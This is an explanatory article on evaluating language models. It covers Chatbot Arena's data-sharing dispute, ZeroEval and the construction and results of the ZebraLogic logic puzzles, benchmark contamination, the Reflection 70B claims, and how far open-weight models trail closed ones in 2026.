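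Arena's current policy also restricts how unreleased models appear, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained*, a second-hand summary from 2026. Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Arena may show strong models or those with uncertain scores more often, and it reweights the votes to compensate. Readers can't tell from any of this how many variants a developer discarded.

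### Training on Arena's questions

Arena's users give developers questions as well as scores, because each question goes to the companies whose models answer it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. On their busiest days, single models from these two companies took part in up to 34% of battles, and one from xAI in 22%. Ai2's highest share was about a tenth of Google's. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

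The two sides disagree less about the total for open models than it seems. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, for a total of 38.6%.

To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, with Arena data making up none, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The 112% gain in the paper's abstract is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%, a rise of 26.4 percentage points. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with the most. So the training seems to have made the model better at Arena-style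 questions without making it more knowledgeable.

Arena rejects the 112% figure as evidence about its own leaderboard because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an LLM rather than human voters. Singh and colleagues had relied on ArenaHard's 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings to link the benchmark to the leaderboard. But that correlation comes from models not trained for this experiment, and a model tuned to ArenaHard's kind of question could gain more on ArenaHard than it would with Arena's voters.

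The objection is sound, and it also applies to WildBench. Its 0.98 correlation with Arena ratings comes from models released by spring 2024, before developers had much reason to train for WildBench. A model trained for WildBench could score higher on it without improving its Arena rating.

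## Contamination, release claims and the gap between open and closed models

Lin's posts are as unhelpful on contamination and model releases as they are on Arena, but he did judge new models elsewhere. In his Hugging Face article of 27 July 2024, he named DeepSeek-V2-Chat as the best open-weight model on his logic puzzles, "significantly better than Llama-3-70B-Instruct". By then Meta had released Llama 3's successor, Llama 3.1. Within a week, Lin's results showed the largest Llama 3.1 model solving 87% of the easy puzzles, compared with 69% for DeepSeek's model.

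He also remarked in the article, under the heading "Unexpected results", that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than the cheaper Flash. In the paper that followed in early 2025, Pro led Flash by 30.5% to 25.0%. Both remarks are about scores that Lin measured, not the developers' claims.

### The same conditions for every model

A developer announcing a model chooses which tests to report and how to run them. How the tests are run can matter as much as which ones are reported, as Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) found in the ZebraLogic paper. GPT-4o solved 31.7% of the puzzles with one attempt at each. With 128 attempts, it got at least one right answer on 69.1% of them. A majority vote over 32 attempts scored 38.0%. It would be honest to report any of these figures, but not to compare one model's score from 128 attempts with another's from a single attempt.

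ZeroEval holds such settings fixed. Its prompt asks for the model's reasoning and then an answer in a set format that a script can read. By default the model always picks the likeliest next token, and it has to finish within 4,096 tokens. The tests are:

- MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU
- GSM, school arithmetic problems in words
- MATH-L5, the hardest level of a set of competition problems
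- CRUX, which asks what short programs do
- ZebraLogic

The "zero" refers to zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked example. ZebraLogic is an exception, since its prompt includes one solved puzzle.

Identical settings don't suit every model. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, couldn't be run with the usual setting for picking tokens, so the ZebraLogic team ran it three times and kept the best result. An earlier version, o1-preview, produced an average of 5,346 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle. A model that reasoned that long in its visible output would reach ZeroEval's default limit before it gave an answer.

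Lin added new models quickly. Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress. The update log in WildEval's early copy of ZeroEval shows the 8-billion-parameter version arriving on 29 July, together with Mistral Large 2, and the 70-billion version two days later. The 405-billion version has no log entry but is in the results, in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 8 bits. These are some of the scores as of 2 August, in percent:

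| Model | Type | GSM | MMLU-Redux | ZebraLogic, easy | CRUX | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 95.6 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 78.8 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 95.4 | 88.0 | 77.9 | 83.6 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | 95.9 | 85.6 | 87.1 | 72.1 | 85.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Open-weight | 95.5 | 83.0 | 80.4 | 72.9 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | Open-weight | 93.9 | 80.8 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 78.0 |
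| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 94.2 | 81.5 | 62.5 | 73.5 | 77.9 |

On average, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by less than two points, but the gap depended heavily on the test. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest GSM score of all thirty models, though so many models scored above 90% that GSM could hardly separate them. On CRUX, Llama trailed GPT-4o by more than eleven points. There were evidently 280 easy puzzles, of which Claude solved 245 and Llama 244.

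### How ZebraLogic works

Each puzzle describes a row of *N* houses. Every house has *M* attributes, such as the owner's name, drink and hobby, and no two houses share a value. In one example with three houses, the clues are:

1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric likes milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks only water.
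6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

Clue 4 puts someone to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker can't be in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2. Eric is therefore in house 3 and the cook is in house 2. Arnold must also be in house 2, which leaves Peter in house 1 with the tea. Eric must be the photographer, so Peter is the gardener.

A program builds each puzzle from its solution. It picks the attributes from a list of 25, always including the name, fills in the grid at random and lists every clue that is true of that grid. Then it tries removing clues one at a time, using a solver to check that the remaining clues still allow only the original grid, and stops when no more can be removed. Lin and his co-authors made 40 puzzles for each of 25 sizes, from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six attributes.

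A script marks the answers in ZebraLogic, so it needs no LLM judge and longer explanations don't raise a model's score. A model gets credit only if every cell is right. But the script doesn't check the reasoning. The team found that o1's visible explanations for large puzzles often had gaps. In one, o1 reached the right answer even though it ruled out only houses 1, 4 and 5 for Bob and put him in house 3 without mentioning house 2.

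Each attribute's values can go into the houses in *N*! ways (*N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1), so the number of possible grids is

$$(N!)^M$$

A puzzle with three houses and three attributes has 6³, or 216, possible grids. One with five of each has 120⁵, or about 25 billion. Adding a fourth house to the smaller puzzle raises the number to 13,824, while adding a fourth attribute raises it to 1,296. Guessing therefore works only on the smallest puzzles, and a model that filled in valid grids at random would solve about 21 of the 1,000 puzzles.

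The number of possible grids is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a clue like "The tea drinker lives in House 3" rules out many grids at once. The team therefore also ran each puzzle 32 times through Z3, a standard logic solver, and counted how often the solver hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. A puzzle with no such conflicts can usually be solved by step-by-step deduction. Most models struggled above about 20 conflicts, or above ten million possible grids.

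### Results by puzzle size

These are the shares of puzzles that models solved completely in the early 2025 paper, in percent, grouped by the number of possible grids:

| Model | Type | All | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 billion | Over 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Closed | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
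| o1-preview | Closed | 71.4 | 98.1 | 88.2 | 59.5 | 17.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 12.8 | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(In one place the paper mistakenly describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet as open-weight.)

Reasoning at length made much more difference than being open. R1 solved more than twice as many puzzles as any open or closed model in the table that didn't reason at length. o1 finished only 2.3 points ahead of R1 overall, solving 37 more of the 400 larger puzzles but 14 fewer of the 600 smaller ones. Some of that lead may come from o1's three runs. The advantage was probably small if the team kept the best complete run, but it could be most of the difference if they kept the best answer to each puzzle.

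The team called the fall in accuracy a "curse of complexity" and suggested that it reflected inherent limits of current models. There is good evidence that making models larger doesn't overcome these limits, since a Llama model with fifty times as many parameters as a smaller one still solved none of the largest puzzles. The evidence is weaker for models that reason at length, because o1 solved two and a half times as many of the largest puzzles as o1-preview.

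The puzzles also revealed a gap between models that Arena's ratings didn't show. In November 2024, GPT-4o mini had a higher Arena rating than Llama 3.1 405B (1,273 to 1,266), but it solved only 20.1% of the puzzles, while Llama solved 32.6%. Logic puzzles are a narrow part of what people want from a chatbot, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The newest entries in Wizwand's *Constraint Satisfaction Reasoning on ZebraLogic*, an online collection of published scores, date from December 2025 but still cover models from 2024. They use a new method, in which the model sees an example and then states the puzzle's constraints in Python code. GPT-4o solved 71.7% of the puzzles this way, compared with 28.2% when it reasoned in words. CodeLlama, an open-weight model with only 13 billion parameters, solved 35.2% with the new method, slightly more than the 33.4% Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved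 in words. The new method tests whether a model can write the constraints down, which is a useful skill but a different one from working through them.

### Contamination and training on the test task

If DeepSeek had trained R1 on Lin's 1,000 puzzles, that would have been contamination. If it had instead written its own generator and trained R1 on a million new puzzles, that would have been training on the test task. None of the test questions would have leaked, but R1's score would still be weaker evidence of how well it reasons about other problems, such as a staff timetable. There is no sign that DeepSeek did either.

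Training on the test task can be legitimate. In his July 2024 article, Lin listed it as a direction for research, asking whether fine-tuning on synthetic logic problems could "improve the general abilities of LLMs". Such puzzles suit both reinforcement learning and testing because a program can score the answers.

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions, but outsiders can seldom do it. In *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found that the developers of only nine of 30 models reported on overlap. Four had released their training data, and the other five had published their methods and statistics. The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* searches large open collections of training text for benchmark questions, but it can't search a company's private data.

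A search for exact text also misses paraphrases. LMSYS raised this problem in 2023 and called for "fresh one-time exams". Wei (2026) proposed correcting inflated scores instead of just detecting them. The method would add some test questions to the training data at known rates, which should show how much exposure raises the score, but it would need the developer's cooperation.

New ZebraLogic puzzles are easy to generate, so a tester could make another 1,000 of the same sizes and compare the scores. A model that had memorised the published set would do worse on the new one. The ZebraLogic paper describes preventing memorisation as a design aim but reports no such comparison. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, ran a similar test on famous puzzles of this type. They disguised the wording but kept the logic, and scores fell sharply, which suggests that models had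 seen the originals in training.

To detect a model that has trained on the task, a tester has to change the kind of problem, because the model would also be good at new puzzles from the same generator. For *MultiZebraLogic*, Bruun and Smart (2025) built puzzles in several languages, with 14 types of clue and eight types of red herring, to compare languages and adjust the difficulty. Until developers start training on red herrings, these should also be harder for a model that has only practised Lin's format than for one that reasons well in general.

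ZeroEval's fixed conditions detect neither problem. They stop a developer from comparing its best of many attempts with a rival's single attempt, but a model that has memorised the answers will reproduce them under any settings. Some of ZeroEval's tests are badly exposed to contamination. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the MATH problems, for instance, come from American contests whose questions are on the web. A high ZebraLogic score is therefore better evidence of reasoning than a high MATH-L5 score from the same model, provided the developer hasn't trained the model on logic puzzles.

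### Keeping test questions out of training data

The WildBench team arranged with WildChat's maintainers to leave the test conversations out of WildChat's public release. Otherwise, any developer who trained on WildChat would also have trained on the test by accident. But the team published the WildBench tasks with their checklists, so a developer could still train a model to satisfy the checklists.

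Ai2 made two versions of ZebraLogic. According to the notes in its *Zebra Logic Bench* collection, the public version has the 1,000 puzzles and about 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the answers hidden. The second version includes the answers, and users must apply for access "to prevent data leakage". However, anyone who logs in and agrees to share contact details can download it, and one count found 13,832 downloads in a month. Many of these may be automatic. EvalScope, a software package for testing models, takes its ZebraLogic questions from the version with the answers. It lists the test as zero-shot, whereas Lin's version is one-shot, so its scores may not be comparable with his.

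Hiding the answers keeps them out of text that developers collect from the web in bulk. But a developer who wants to train on the test can still find them with an ordinary solver, because the clues determine the solution. The main protection is that anyone can generate new puzzles, which is not true of WildBench's requests.

A tester could keep the questions private as well, but then outsiders can't check them for errors and have to trust whoever runs the test. Most benchmarks are public. CodeSOTA's *Every lab quotes the same benchmarks. How many can you train on?* counted 47 benchmarks that leading developers cite and classed 33 as fully open, meaning both the questions and the answers are public.

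### Reflection 70B

A developer's claims can also fail for reasons unrelated to training data. In early September 2024, Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, launched Reflection 70B as the world's best open model. It was supposedly a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The Decoder (2024) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the model did worse than Llama 3.1 70B.

Shumer replied that an error in uploading the parameters to Hugging Face had left the public files a mixture of several models. He then gave selected testers access to a version on his own servers. It did better, but Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* reported that Artificial Analysis still couldn't match his scores. Such access is also weak evidence, since testers can't see which model is producing the answers. Five days after the launch, Shumer wrote, "I got ahead of myself," and apologised.

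Outsiders could test the claim within days because Shumer had published the parameters. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, was pleased that so many people had tried to reproduce the results and called it "science acting correctly". ZeroEval could have been used for such a test, but there is no record that Lin was involved.

### How far open-weight models trail in 2026

Outside evidence supports Lin's comparison for the summer of 2024. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Llama 3.1 405B scores 128, the same as GPT-4o and two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Llama came out, it ranked second of the 67 models that Epoch tracked. It is now tied for 169th of 248, and the best model scores 173. On MATH Level 5, Llama scored 50%, and the best score is now 98%.

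The leading open-weight models of 2026 are newer Chinese ones, and on some tests they are very close to the closed models. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's ranking for frontend coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). It remained behind Claude Fable 5, according to AINews (2026). On PostTrainBench, a test for AI agents, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were effectively tied, at 34.29% and 34.08%.

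GLM-5.2 also contrasts with Reflection. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.2 ranked just behind Opus 4.8 in coding, and Latent Space (2026) reported that an outside evaluation supported those results.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was harder to check at launch in autumn 2026. Willison (2026), in *110 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*, noted that Moonshot's own benchmarks put it about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at half the price of Opus. Moonshot promised to publish the parameters by 4 November but initially offered the model only through its own service, so outsiders couldn't yet run it themselves as they had run Reflection.

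Small differences on release-day benchmarks may not mean much. In *Lecture 12* of a course on training language models, Lambert gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same week of February 2026. Their scores were nearly equal and "settled nothing" about which one to use. People found the differences by working with the models, especially on long tasks.

Lin's 2024 tables are obsolete for choosing a model today, but the ZebraLogic results suggest studying the present gap by comparing models at each level of difficulty. In early 2025, R1 was ahead of o1 on the smaller puzzles but solved only two-thirds as many of the largest. The 2026 coding results give one overall score per model, so they can't show whether open-weight models still fall behind first on the hardest problems.
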